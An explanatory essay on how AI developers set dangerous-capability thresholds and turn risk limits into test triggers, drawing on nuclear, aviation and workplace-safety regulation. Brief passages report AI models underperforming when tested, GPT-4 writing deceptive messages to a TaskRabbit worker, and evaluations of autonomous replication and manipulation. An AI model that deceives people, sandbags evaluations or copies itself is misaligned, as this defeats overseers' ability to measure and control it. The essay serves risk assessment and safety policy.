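# Dangerous-capability thresholds and the line between knowing a hazard and accepting its risk

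## Hazards, risks and capability tests

A dangerous-capability threshold is a described level of ability at which the developer of an AI model promises to add safeguards, delay release or stop work. These abilities, which could contribute to mass harm, include helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon, attacking the computer systems a country runs on, and automating the research that produces more capable AI. Developers look for them with capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do a specified dangerous task or help a person do it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies that set out which dangers they test for and what they will do when they find one.

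Developers need such tests because they do not choose a model's abilities one by one. A general-purpose model, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, picks up its skills in training, and some of them surprise its developers. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) warned in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that a company could end up with a model skilled in cyber-offence or weapons design without having sought either skill. Finding such a skill shows only what the model can do. How likely it is to lead to harm and whether the developer may go ahead are separate questions.

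### Hazard, risk and residual risk

In *Hazard and Risk*, Ireland's workplace-safety regulator, the HSA, explains the difference between the two with the example of water spilled in a room. The water is a hazard because people can slip on it. A barrier across the doorway leaves the water just as slippery, so the hazard is unchanged, but the risk drops because hardly anyone will fall. Someone could still climb over the barrier, and the remaining chance of a fall is the residual risk. The engineering dictionary Electropedia gives the standard wording in its entry *residual risk* (2013): "risk remaining after protective measures have been taken".

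Britain's product-safety regulator, OPSS, defines a hazard as "a potential source of harm". By that definition, a model that can coach a person with modest scientific training through making a biological weapon is a hazard even if nobody ever misuses it. It carries little risk on a locked server with no users, but far more if millions of people can use it. The developer can reduce the risk by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring conversations and banning users who keep making such requests. The residual risk is the chance that someone gets the model to help anyway, or steals its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and runs a copy with no safeguards.

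Mopping the floor would be a different kind of measure because it removes the hazard itself, and the HSA puts elimination at the top of its list of controls. Something similar is sometimes possible with AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which over 100 experts contributed, researchers have shown that filtering training data can keep a model from learning about biological threats. However, most safeguards in company frameworks are barriers that leave the ability intact.

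OPSS treats risk as a function of the level of a hazard, meaning how severe the harm could be and how many people it could reach, and the likelihood that the harm happens. The HSA mentions only likelihood in its one-line definition, but it also considers severity when it grades risks. Both hazard level and likelihood matter for AI, because the harms that worry people most may be very unlikely but enormous.

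A risk assessment has to specify which event its likelihood refers to, because a system that looks extremely safe per conversation can look alarming over a year. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) compares the likelihood that a given interaction with an AI system causes harm with the likelihood that at least one does so within a year. Suppose, for illustration, that each conversation has a one-in-a-billion chance of contributing to a disaster and that users hold a billion conversations a year. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance per conversation and n the number of conversations. This is about 63 per cent.

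The same paper points out that statisticians also differ over harms that nobody has yet observed. A frequentist, who estimates probabilities from recorded frequencies, may put the probability of such a harm at zero. A Bayesian starts from a prior estimate and gets a probability above zero even when there are no recorded cases. Anyone estimating the probability of a kind of catastrophe that has never happened has to choose between these approaches, without data that could settle the choice.

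Writers on AI use "hazard" in different ways. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* applies it to any event or activity that could cause harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe to operate), distinguishes the hazard, which is the source of harm, from the hazardous event. The paper also questions the habit of counting only catastrophes. It asks whether, when developers have given a system a badly specified goal, a hazardous event occurs only once the damage runs to billions of dollars. The definitions above resolve this question, because the bad specification is a hazard from the start and the size of the damage is part of the risk.

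### From test to decision

A test for a dangerous ability makes sense only as part of a longer chain of reasoning, which begins with a threat scenario. This is an account of how the harm would come about: who the attacker is, what they already have, and where they would fail today. For a biological attack the scenario might be a small group with some university science that cannot get past the practical difficulties of laboratory work. From the scenario the testers learn which abilities to look for. Google DeepMind, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), starts from the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and works back to the smallest set of abilities a model would need for them. (METR is a non-profit that tests AI models and studies company frameworks.)

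The capability evaluation then shows how far the model has those abilities. Evaluators next estimate uplift, the difference between what the group could do with the model and without it. This comparison matters because much dangerous information is already in libraries and on the web, so a model that can recite a textbook may add almost nothing. A model that can work out why an experiment failed and suggest a remedy may add a great deal, even if both models get the same score on a written test.

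METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes the safeguards a developer would need if its model gave large uplift to people trying to build biological weapons. The developer would have to ensure, with very high reliability, that no user inside or outside the company could get the model to help with a weapon. If it could not, it would have to refrain from deploying the model, even internally. It would also need security strong enough to stop any malicious group from stealing the weights. Without that security, it would have to protect the weights as well as it could and develop no further models with such abilities until its security was good enough. A developer that met both requirements could keep offering the model, which matters because the same abilities are likely to be useful in medicine.

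The *International AI Safety Report* describes how company frameworks commonly require an evaluation of the model's abilities before any safeguards are in place and an analysis of residual risk, or a safety case, afterwards. In the first assessment, testers measure what the model could do for an attacker who had got past every safeguard. In the second, they measure how hard the safeguards are to get past, so a good result, such as a model that reliably refuses harmful requests, doesn't show how much damage a stolen copy could do.

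The result bears on at least three decisions. The first is whether to train a more capable model. Shevlane and colleagues proposed that developers study weaker models, forecast what the planned one will be able to do, and, if the signs are bad enough, delay or pause the training run or train a smaller model. The second is whether to let staff use the model. A model that writes code for the company's engineers could insert subtle weaknesses, so internal use may need its own evaluation. The third is release, which Shevlane and colleagues treat as a gradual widening of access while evidence about safety builds up. Testing continues after release because users find new applications and the developer may connect the model to new tools.

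Someone must ultimately judge whether the residual risk is low enough. The *International AI Safety Report* found no established mechanism for checking such judgements before a model is released. Many frameworks use a model's level of capability as a proxy for risk, because capability is much easier to measure than the probability of a catastrophe. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) explains that developers presume certain levels of capability pose an unacceptable risk unless protective measures are in place.

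### What a capability evaluation looks like

The simplest capability test is a set of questions. Specialists write problems in fields such as virology or computer security, and testers compare the model's answers with those of human experts. Question sets are easy to rerun on each new model. However, a model can use a shortcut to find the right option in a multiple-choice test, and once most models score near the top, the test no longer distinguishes between them.

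Agent tasks come closer to practice. Testers give the model tools, such as a computer it can operate, and a goal that takes many steps to reach. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) used such tasks to explore whether models could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles, abilities they named autonomous replication and adaptation. To test manipulation, Google DeepMind built a game in which the model has to lead an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. Such tests can themselves do some harm. During one evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-4, testers used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit.

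A human uplift trial measures how much a model helps people with a task, which is the quantity that matters in the threat scenario. One group attempts the task with the model, a comparable group attempts it without, and the difference in their results is the uplift. These trials are slow and need many participants, so developers tend to combine them with other tests. According to METR's *Common Elements*, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) by combining uplift trials on novices with a public set of biology questions and a test of how well the model could automate one part of the work behind a biological threat.

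In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and probe the model for dangerous capabilities. Unlike a fixed test, red-teaming can be adapted as it proceeds, and it may reveal a danger that no one had written a question about. The results depend heavily on who the specialists are, how long they have and what access they get. The *International AI Safety Report* explicitly cautions that a red team finding nothing does not show that the risk is low.

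All four methods measure ability, but harm also depends on other conditions. Shevlane and colleagues distinguished a model's capabilities from its propensity to use them harmfully, and proposed testing the propensity separately with alignment evaluations. Other conditions lie outside the model. Someone must want to cause the harm, obtain the materials and avoid being caught, and even well-resourced terrorist groups determined to cause extreme harm often fail. A model can therefore score highly on capability tests and still lead to very little damage.

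A reassuring score can also mislead. GPT-3 had been in use for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps significantly improved its performance, so earlier tests had missed an ability it already had. Models can also underperform when tested, a problem that belongs in the discussion of test error. Some harms come from ordinary use and don't show up in the scores. In one study that the *International AI Safety Report* cites, researchers trained models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories, while their benchmark results stayed close to those of more reliable models.

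Shevlane and colleagues proposed a rule of thumb that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). The rule assumes that misuse or misalignment will occur instead of estimating how likely either is. This is prudent when nobody can make the estimate, but a developer who follows the rule knows only that the model is a serious hazard, not how large the risk is.

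### How testing came to govern development

In early 2023 ARC Evals, the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team (later METR), tested whether GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could spread on their own before the companies released them widely. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* followed in May, with contributors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. It proposed a general version of this practice, in which test results would inform, or even bind, decisions about training, deployment and security.

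Anthropic published the first company framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* identifies the policy's most notable feature as a commitment to pause the scaling of models, or delay their deployment, whenever the company's ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. In effect, uplift separated the second level from the third. A level-2 model might give instructions for a biological weapon, but they would be unreliable or add nothing to what a search engine could supply. A level-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks.

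A week later METR, still under its old name, set out the general idea. It hoped to win over people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it too early to worry. Development would continue unless tests revealed dangerous abilities. This works only if the tests are accurate, and METR conceded that nobody could yet be sure of building tests that caught the early signs without constant false alarms. It also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed in 2024.

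Governments took up the idea at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* reports that each company agreed to publish a framework stating the threshold at which severe risks, without adequate mitigation, would be "deemed intolerable". The signatories would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep the risk below that threshold. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. By December 2025, METR counted four more signatories and twelve published company policies. Nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds, and eight gave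 conditions for halting development.

The Seoul text refers to intolerable risk, but the companies mostly based their thresholds on what a model can do. Where should a threshold be set if a model is unacceptable because of its probability of causing harm, but developers can test only its abilities? And if a developer knows that its model has crossed the threshold and carries on, has it made an ordinary decision to accept a risk, or has it been reckless, meaning that it consciously took a substantial and unjustified risk?

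## How much risk is too much

Developers can set a threshold for the computation that goes into a model, the model's capabilities, the events it could help cause, or the probability of harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that build the most capable models, describes all four kinds in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Most safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which don't specify how much risk the developer is accepting.

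### Four kinds of threshold

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model gets extra scrutiny. Computation is easy to count, and models trained with more of it have so far tended to be more capable. But better training methods can produce a dangerous model with less computation, and a large model may have only harmless skills. The Forum therefore considers compute useful at best as a first filter.

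A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the developer has promised to act. An outcome-based threshold starts with outcomes the developer regards as intolerable. The developer describes how someone could use a model to cause them and tests whether its own model would make this possible when other tools would not. A risk threshold limits the estimated probability of a harm of a stated size.

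The table applies each kind to the same danger, an attack with a deadly and contagious pathogen. The numbers are illustrative.

| Threshold | A rule of this kind |
|---|---|
| Compute | Test the model's biological abilities if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. |
| Capability | Add safeguards if the model can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal, transmissible pathogen. |
| Outcome-based | Withhold the model if it would let a small group start an epidemic that the group could not start with other tools. |
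| Risk | Withhold the model if its release would raise the yearly probability of an attack killing over 1,000 people by more than 1 in 10,000. |

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues that capability thresholds often neglect outside conditions, such as the number and skill of attackers. If the number of groups trying to make biological weapons doubles, the risk from an unchanged model goes up, but the model is no closer to its capability threshold.

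Capability thresholds are often loosely worded as well. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) accepts that "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon is the right concern, but finds the phrase too vague to enforce consistently without a number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 0 per cent on whether it expressed its risk tolerance fully in numbers. The framework describes severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no probability for any of its specific risks. Governments have no agreed figure either. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found it still unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate.

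### Working back from a tolerated risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they state directly how much risk is too much. The main drawback of risk thresholds is that nobody can yet evaluate them reliably. The paper therefore recommends that companies define risk thresholds first, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. If estimates of AI risk improve, it recommends giving risk thresholds a more direct role.

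A made-up example shows how the second step could work. Suppose a developer will accept an increase of at most 1 in 10,000 in the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Its experts believe that ten groups a year have the motive and the materials, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without the model. If s is a group's chance of success with the model, the added yearly risk is about 10 × (s − 0.00001), which reaches the limit when s is 0.00002. The developer would therefore set the capability threshold at the point where the model doubles a group's chance of success, and testers would look for an uplift of that size.

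The answer depends heavily on the number of groups. If there were 100, the model would reach the limit by improving each group's chances by only 10 per cent, which a small trial could easily miss. The developer has still only turned a guess about terrorists into a guess about the threshold, but critics can now see the guess and dispute it, and the developer can revise it when the evidence changes. A developer that writes only "meaningful uplift" also relies on such a guess. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, note that capability thresholds implicitly encode a tolerance for risk.

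Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, want developers to make up for poor estimates by leaving a margin of safety. They call for "good, not perfect" thresholds, set at a "substantial" increase in risk, before it becomes "severe". For a model whose weights the developer plans to publish, they suggest a threshold perhaps halfway to human expert level, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. They also propose that developers set some thresholds without regard to safeguards, since users can get round almost all of them.

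For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Raman and colleagues put the threshold where a model is substantially more useful to an attacker than the internet, scientific literature and technical manuals. They concede that giving novices such knowledge might be tolerable if novices had almost no chance of obtaining the materials. They set the threshold low anyway, because reliable estimates of that chance don't exist.

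Their proposal also has a lower bound. If any measurable uplift counted as intolerable, developers would have a reason to avoid sensitive tests. They give a 10 per cent gain on a single measure, such as accuracy, as an example of an effect that testers might detect but that need not be significant. Yet in the example with 100 groups, a 10 per cent gain in the chance of a successful attack used up the whole allowance. Applying a word such as "substantial" still requires an estimate of who might attack and how a gain in a test would affect their chances of success.

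### Limits in nuclear power, aviation and workplace safety

Other industries have had to decide how much risk to allow, and some of their regulators have published numbers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes how it arrived at its own in *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, the NRC's advisers recommended numerical goals for reactor safety. The NRC adopted a final policy in 1986.

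Under that policy, a reactor should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of prompt death that an average person living within a mile already faces from other accidents. If other accidents kill 1 person in 2,000 each year, the reactor may add an annual risk of at most 1 in 2 million. A second goal limits the added risk of fatal cancer for people within ten miles to 0.1 per cent of their cancer risk from all other causes.

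These goals are hard to check at a particular plant, so the NRC also uses measures tied more directly to the reactor. One is the probability of severe damage to the reactor core, which should be below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. At that limit, 100 reactors would average one such accident a century. In 1990 the Commission called the figure "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" but declined to make it a licensing requirement because the calculations were too uncertain. It had also suggested a limit of 1 in a million per reactor per year for a "large release" of radioactivity, but its staff could not find a practical definition of the term, and the Commission stopped trying to define it in 1993.

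The NRC's arrangement is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommend for AI. The health goals set out what matters, and engineers work with a substitute they can estimate. However, nuclear engineers can trace a path from a damaged core to a release of radiation and then deaths, with a probability at each stage, while AI developers have a much poorer account of the path from a test score to an attack.

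The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets a much smaller limit, partly because it covers one flight hour and one kind of failure. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) calls a failure catastrophic if it would kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. Each such failure should have an average probability on the order of 1 in a billion per flight hour or less. A "hazardous" failure, which might kill or seriously injure a few people, may have a probability of up to about 1 in 10 million per flight hour.

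The limit of one per billion flight hours comes from a rough calculation for Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. That gave a limit of one per 10 million flight hours for all catastrophic system failures together. Checking the total for every design was impractical, so they assumed the systems could fail catastrophically in at most 100 ways and gave each an equal share of the limit, which was one per billion flight hours.

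If an AI developer allowed a probability of 1 in 10,000 for each of ten threat scenarios, instead of dividing that figure among them, the total could be nearly 1 in 1,000. Raman and colleagues, drawing on Koessler and colleagues, point out that a limit has to be stricter when it covers fewer scenarios or a shorter period.

The FAA requires more than a low calculated probability. It doesn't allow a design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, almost regardless of how unlikely engineers believe that failure to be. A low estimate doesn't make the design acceptable if experience shows that the failure can happen.

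Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sorts risks into bands, an approach Koessler and colleagues discuss as a possible model. A risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year is unacceptable for workers, and the limit is 1 in 10,000 for members of the public when someone else imposes the risk on them. The HSE regards a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable, which means taking further precautions until their cost is grossly disproportionate to the safety they would add.

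### Why larger disasters get lower limits

Limits on the risk to an individual give no special weight to many people dying at once. A factory that exposes each of 100 neighbours to a small, separate risk may pose the same risk to any one of them as a factory that could kill all 100 in a single explosion. Regulators use societal-risk curves to distinguish such cases. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows the highest tolerated frequency of accidents that kill at least N people.

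In 1967, F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority proposed an early version of the curve for reactors that used the amount of radioactive iodine released instead of the number of deaths, N. The slope of the curve reflects the regulator's judgement about large accidents. If the tolerated frequency falls tenfold whenever N rises tenfold, N multiplied by the frequency is constant along the curve. If the frequency falls faster, the regulator gives large accidents more weight than their expected number of deaths alone would.

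Under the Dutch rule that Koessler and colleagues describe, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. The rule tolerates a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills ten or more people, but only 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100 or more. The NRC history describes a milder proposal from 1980, in which the Commission's advisers gave early deaths a "risk aversion coefficient" of 1.2. Used as an exponent, this makes an accident that kills 1,000 people count as much as about 4,000 separate deaths.

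There are reasons to treat one large disaster as worse than many small accidents that kill as many people in total. A large disaster can overwhelm hospitals, destroy a whole community and damage trust in institutions that people need afterwards. The case against doing so is that each victim loses as much in a small accident as in a large one. If a regulator spends its budget on preventing rare disasters when the same money would save more people from common accidents, more people can be expected to die.

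For AI, the choice of slope matters a great deal because the possible harms extend to the death of everyone. Suppose one curve has the Dutch slope and another holds expected deaths constant, and both set the tolerated probability of ten deaths at 1 in 100,000 a year. At 8 billion deaths, the tolerated probability on the Dutch curve is 800 million times lower. Neither result has much authority. The Dutch drew their rule for industrial accidents, and nobody chose its slope with human extinction in mind.

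### The break-even probability

A limit can also come from comparing the danger with the cost of avoiding it. Suppose that a developer can release a model now or wait until it has better safeguards. Let C be the cost of the delay, L the loss from a catastrophe and p the probability that releasing now causes one. The expected loss from releasing now is p × L. If waiting would remove the danger, it is the cheaper choice whenever p × L is greater than C. The two choices are equal at

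p* = C / L

If the delay costs $2 billion and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the break-even probability p* is 0.2 per cent. At a probability of 0.1 per cent, the expected loss is $1 billion, so releasing is cheaper. At 1 per cent, it is $10 billion, so the developer should wait.

Waiting seldom removes a danger completely. If it lowers the probability from p to q, it saves (p − q) × L, and only this saving should be compared with C. A delay that halves the risk is worth $2 billion only if the initial risk was above 0.4 per cent. Postponing the same release with the same safeguards saves little or nothing.

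Much also depends on whose losses are counted. C should include the losses of patients who would have benefited from a model's medical uses, as well as the company's lost sales. L should include harm to people who never used the model. A company that considered only its own money would leave most of this out. If bankruptcy capped its loss at $100 billion, its break-even probability would be 2 per cent, ten times society's. At any probability between 0.2 and 2 per cent, the company would expect to gain from a release even though society as a whole would expect to lose.

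Nuclear regulators have made similar comparisons but restricted their use. The NRC's advisers proposed in 1980 that a plant should spend up to $1 million to avert a delayed death from cancer and up to $5 million to avert an early death. They also proposed upper limits on risk that a plant could not exceed, whatever the cost of meeting them. The British bands similarly allow costs to be weighed only for risks below the limit.

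Raman and colleagues' position is compatible with setting a ceiling on risk and using the break-even calculation for risks below it. They call intolerable risks absolute and see no benefit that could justify failing to make reasonable efforts to avoid them. But they define the intolerable level by likelihood as well as severity, and they want regulators to advise on weighing benefits against substantial risks that fall short of it. Someone still has to choose the probability at which a risk becomes intolerable. Otherwise the rule would either prohibit anything that could conceivably lead to disaster or leave developers to decide for themselves what "intolerable" means.

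### Extinction and consent

If the possible loss is human extinction, the first difficulty is valuing L. In 1980 the NRC's advisers proposed a figure of $5 million for each early death. At that figure, 8 billion lives come to $40,000 trillion, and with C still at $2 billion, p* is 1 in 20 million. This counts only people alive now. If L also includes everyone who might have lived in the future, p* falls further, and there is no agreed point at which to stop counting.

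Some people conclude that the loss is infinite, which makes p* zero. The formula then stops being useful, because almost any choice could conceivably lead to extinction. Even waiting could, for example if the delayed model would have helped stop a natural pandemic. A decision-maker who treats extinction as infinitely bad can only choose the path with the lower probability of extinction.

Finite values have the opposite problem. Suppose delay would cost the world $100 trillion in lost growth and medical progress. With the same value for 8 billion lives, p* is 1 in 400, so a 0.2 per cent chance of killing everyone would be acceptable under the formula. Many people would reject that conclusion even if they accepted every number in it. A price per life that makes sense when survivors pay for small improvements in safety has no obvious meaning when nobody would be left to benefit.

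The calculation also leaves out who gains and who loses. A company's customers and shareholders may receive most of the benefit of an early release, while people who have never heard of the model share the danger. Koessler and colleagues treat consent as a separate consideration for this reason. The HSE's limits partly account for consent, since the limit for the public is ten times stricter than the limit for workers, who chose the job and are paid for it.

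If a catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's risk of death equals the probability of the catastrophe. In the first example, with its $2 billion and $1 trillion, a release breaks even at a probability of 0.2 per cent a year. That is 20 times the British limit for the public, so the limit would forbid the release. For smaller disasters the same limit can be too weak. A 0.2 per cent chance of killing 1 per cent of humanity gives each person an average risk of 1 in 50,000, which is within the limit even though 80 million people would die if it happened. A rule for AI would need both an individual limit and a societal one.

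Nobody can ask 8 billion people for their consent, so political authorities have to decide for them. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds. In a survey of AI experts that Raman and colleagues cite, between 51 and 78 per cent agreed that third parties should set them. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, want governments, academics and civil society to help choose the thresholds as well as check compliance, with plans that include refusing a release. This would be fairer than leaving the choice to the company that profits. It would not fully solve the consent problem, because a national regulator answers to its own citizens and a pandemic would also reach people in other countries.

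### Three in a million

In one famous story, scientists set a numerical limit on the risk of extinction. In 1942, physicists working on the atomic bomb considered whether its heat could start a nuclear reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn the whole atmosphere. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Arthur Compton, who had directed the project's Chicago laboratory, for a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*. By her account, Compton would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the project continued.

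Taken at face value, a limit of three in a million looks strict if only expected deaths among the living count. The world had about 2.3 billion people, so that probability amounted to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the war caused on an average day. A bomb that shortened the war by a day could therefore have justified the risk. The limit looks lax if future generations count as well, and nobody had asked the people then alive whether they accepted the risk.

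Historians have good reason to doubt the figure. It comes from Buck's paraphrase of a conversation about events 17 years earlier. Compton's own memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), describes a different test, by which nobody should make the bomb unless the calculations showed firmly that it could not ignite the air or the sea. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, said in the 1970s that ignition was impossible and that the three-in-a-million figure came from a misunderstanding.

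The technical work supports Bethe's account of how the physicists reasoned. In a 1946 Los Alamos report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller compared the energy that burning nitrogen would release with the energy that the hot gas would lose as radiation, and found that the losses always exceeded the gains. This margin of safety came from physics, so nobody had to choose a tolerable chance of extinction. AI developers have no comparable theory with which to show that a dangerous outcome is impossible.

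Even a calculation of that kind can be wrong. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argue that the chance of an error in a safety argument may be far larger than the tiny probability the argument yields. For example, Los Alamos's Castle Bravo bomb exploded in 1954 with about two and a half times the predicted force because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. If one safety argument in 1,000 contains a serious mistake, an estimate of three in a million gives little reassurance until the argument has been independently checked.

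### Estimating without an accident record

A common objection to risk thresholds is that AI has caused no catastrophe from which to estimate a probability. The Frontier Model Forum says methods from aviation are hard to transfer to AI, partly because historical data is lacking and AI could fail in entirely new ways. Raman and colleagues add that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear line.

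A record of accidents would not help much with limits this low. Even if the world stayed the same from year to year, it would take about 1,500 years without a catastrophe to show with 95 per cent confidence that the yearly probability was below 0.2 per cent. Aviation has the same problem with individual failures, since one aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to complete a billion hours. Engineers instead break a catastrophe into smaller failures, measure or estimate how often each occurs, and combine the results. They also check whether one cause could produce several failures at once.

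Nuclear regulators began in a similar position. The NRC history dates the first method for calculating the safety of the main type of American reactor to a 1975 study. When the Commission adopted its safety goals in 1986, it acknowledged large uncertainties due to a lack of experience with severe accidents. It therefore used average estimates, asked for an account of the uncertainties, and required several layers of protection whatever the calculations showed. Its advisers had expected many decisions to rest mainly or entirely on engineering judgement, but thought numerical goals would still provide a standard for that judgement.

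This is a fair answer for accidents but a weaker one for misuse. The NRC left sabotage out of its safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. Terrorist use of an AI model is much more like sabotage than equipment failure, since people choose their targets and change their methods when a defence works. The FAA similarly doesn't consider it feasible to quantify mistakes by crews or mechanics. It also exempts some emergency equipment from the probability rules because evacuations can happen in too many ways, and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

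An AI developer could also require certain protections whatever the estimated probability of harm. For example, it might require that no single safeguard failure could give a user full access to a model's help with biological weapons. But it would still have to decide which abilities need such protection, and that involves judging how likely harm is, even if nobody writes down a number.

A rough estimate may be enough for a decision if it can be compared with a break-even probability. Suppose a $2 billion delay pays for itself when the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe is 0.2 per cent. Half of a developer's experts put the chance at 0.01 per cent and the other half at 1 per cent. Weighted equally, their estimates average about 0.5 per cent, so the developer should wait. Half its experts think the danger negligible, but the high estimate contributes nearly all of the expected loss. If every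 expert gave a figure below 0.05 per cent, their disagreement would not affect the choice. The estimate would need to be precise only if it were close to 0.2 per cent, in which case a short delay for more testing could be worth its cost.

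## Turning a test result into a trigger

A developer that has set a limit on risk still has to decide which test results would mean the risk exceeds that limit. Because tests produce scores rather than probabilities of catastrophe, the developer has to estimate how many of the models it tests are dangerous, how often dangerous and safe models get a given score, and how often a dangerous model leads to disaster once people can use it. It can then set a trigger before anyone runs the test. The trigger is the result that will lead to a safeguard, a delay or a pause.

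### From a limit to a cut-off

Suppose 5 per cent of new models are dangerous, and a test catches 90 per cent of these but wrongly flags 20 per cent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous, and the test flags 45 of them. It also flags 190 of the 950 safe models. Of the 235 flagged models, 45 are dangerous, so a positive result raises the chance of danger from 5 per cent to about 19 per cent. The other 765 models pass, including 5 dangerous ones, so a negative result lowers the chance to about 0.65 per cent. The calculation for a positive result is an application of Bayes' rule:

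P(dangerous | flagged) = (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.19

Suppose a dangerous model, once released, has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Releasing a flagged model then carries a risk of about 1.9 per cent, and releasing one that passed carries about 0.065 per cent. If the limit is 0.2 per cent, the break-even probability from the earlier example, the flagged model's risk is almost ten times the limit and the other's is about a third of it. An untested model would carry a risk of 0.5 per cent, so the developer could not release it either.

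The developer should act on every flag, even though four out of five flagged models are safe. The stakes are high enough that a trigger doesn't have to pick out models that are probably dangerous. Acting can mean adding safeguards rather than shelving the model. If safeguards cut the chance that a dangerous model causes a catastrophe from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the risk from a flagged model falls to 0.19 per cent, just inside the limit.

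Most tests give a score instead of a pass or fail, so the developer also has to choose the cut-off. Dividing the limit of 0.2 per cent by the 10 per cent chance of catastrophe gives 2 per cent, the highest tolerable chance that a model is dangerous. The cut-off belongs at the score where the chance of danger rises past 2 per cent. The table shows how this might look for the same 1,000 models on a test marked out of 100.

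| Score | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance that a model with this score is dangerous | Chance of catastrophe if released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 2 | 570 | 0.35% | 0.035% |
| 50–59 | 3 | 190 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 60–69 | 10 | 114 | 8.1% | 0.81% |
| 70 or more | 35 | 76 | 32% | 3.2% |

The trigger should be a score of 60. Models that score below 70 have an average risk of 0.17 per cent, but this average does not justify a trigger of 70. The developer knows the score of the particular model it wants to release, and a model in the 60s carries four times the tolerated risk.

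Nobody has a collection of 1,000 models known to be dangerous or safe, so experts have to estimate these numbers. The starting figure of 5 per cent matters as much as the quality of the test. If more than about 14 per cent of new models were dangerous, passing the same test would no longer bring the risk below the limit. A developer whose models are becoming more capable therefore can't keep an old cut-off just because the test hasn't changed.

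### What a clean result rules out

Many tests consist of repeated attempts at a dangerous task. A model that fails every time may be unable to do the task, or it may succeed occasionally but have failed these attempts by chance. If it succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest success rate consistent with that result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5 per cent. It is roughly 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three.

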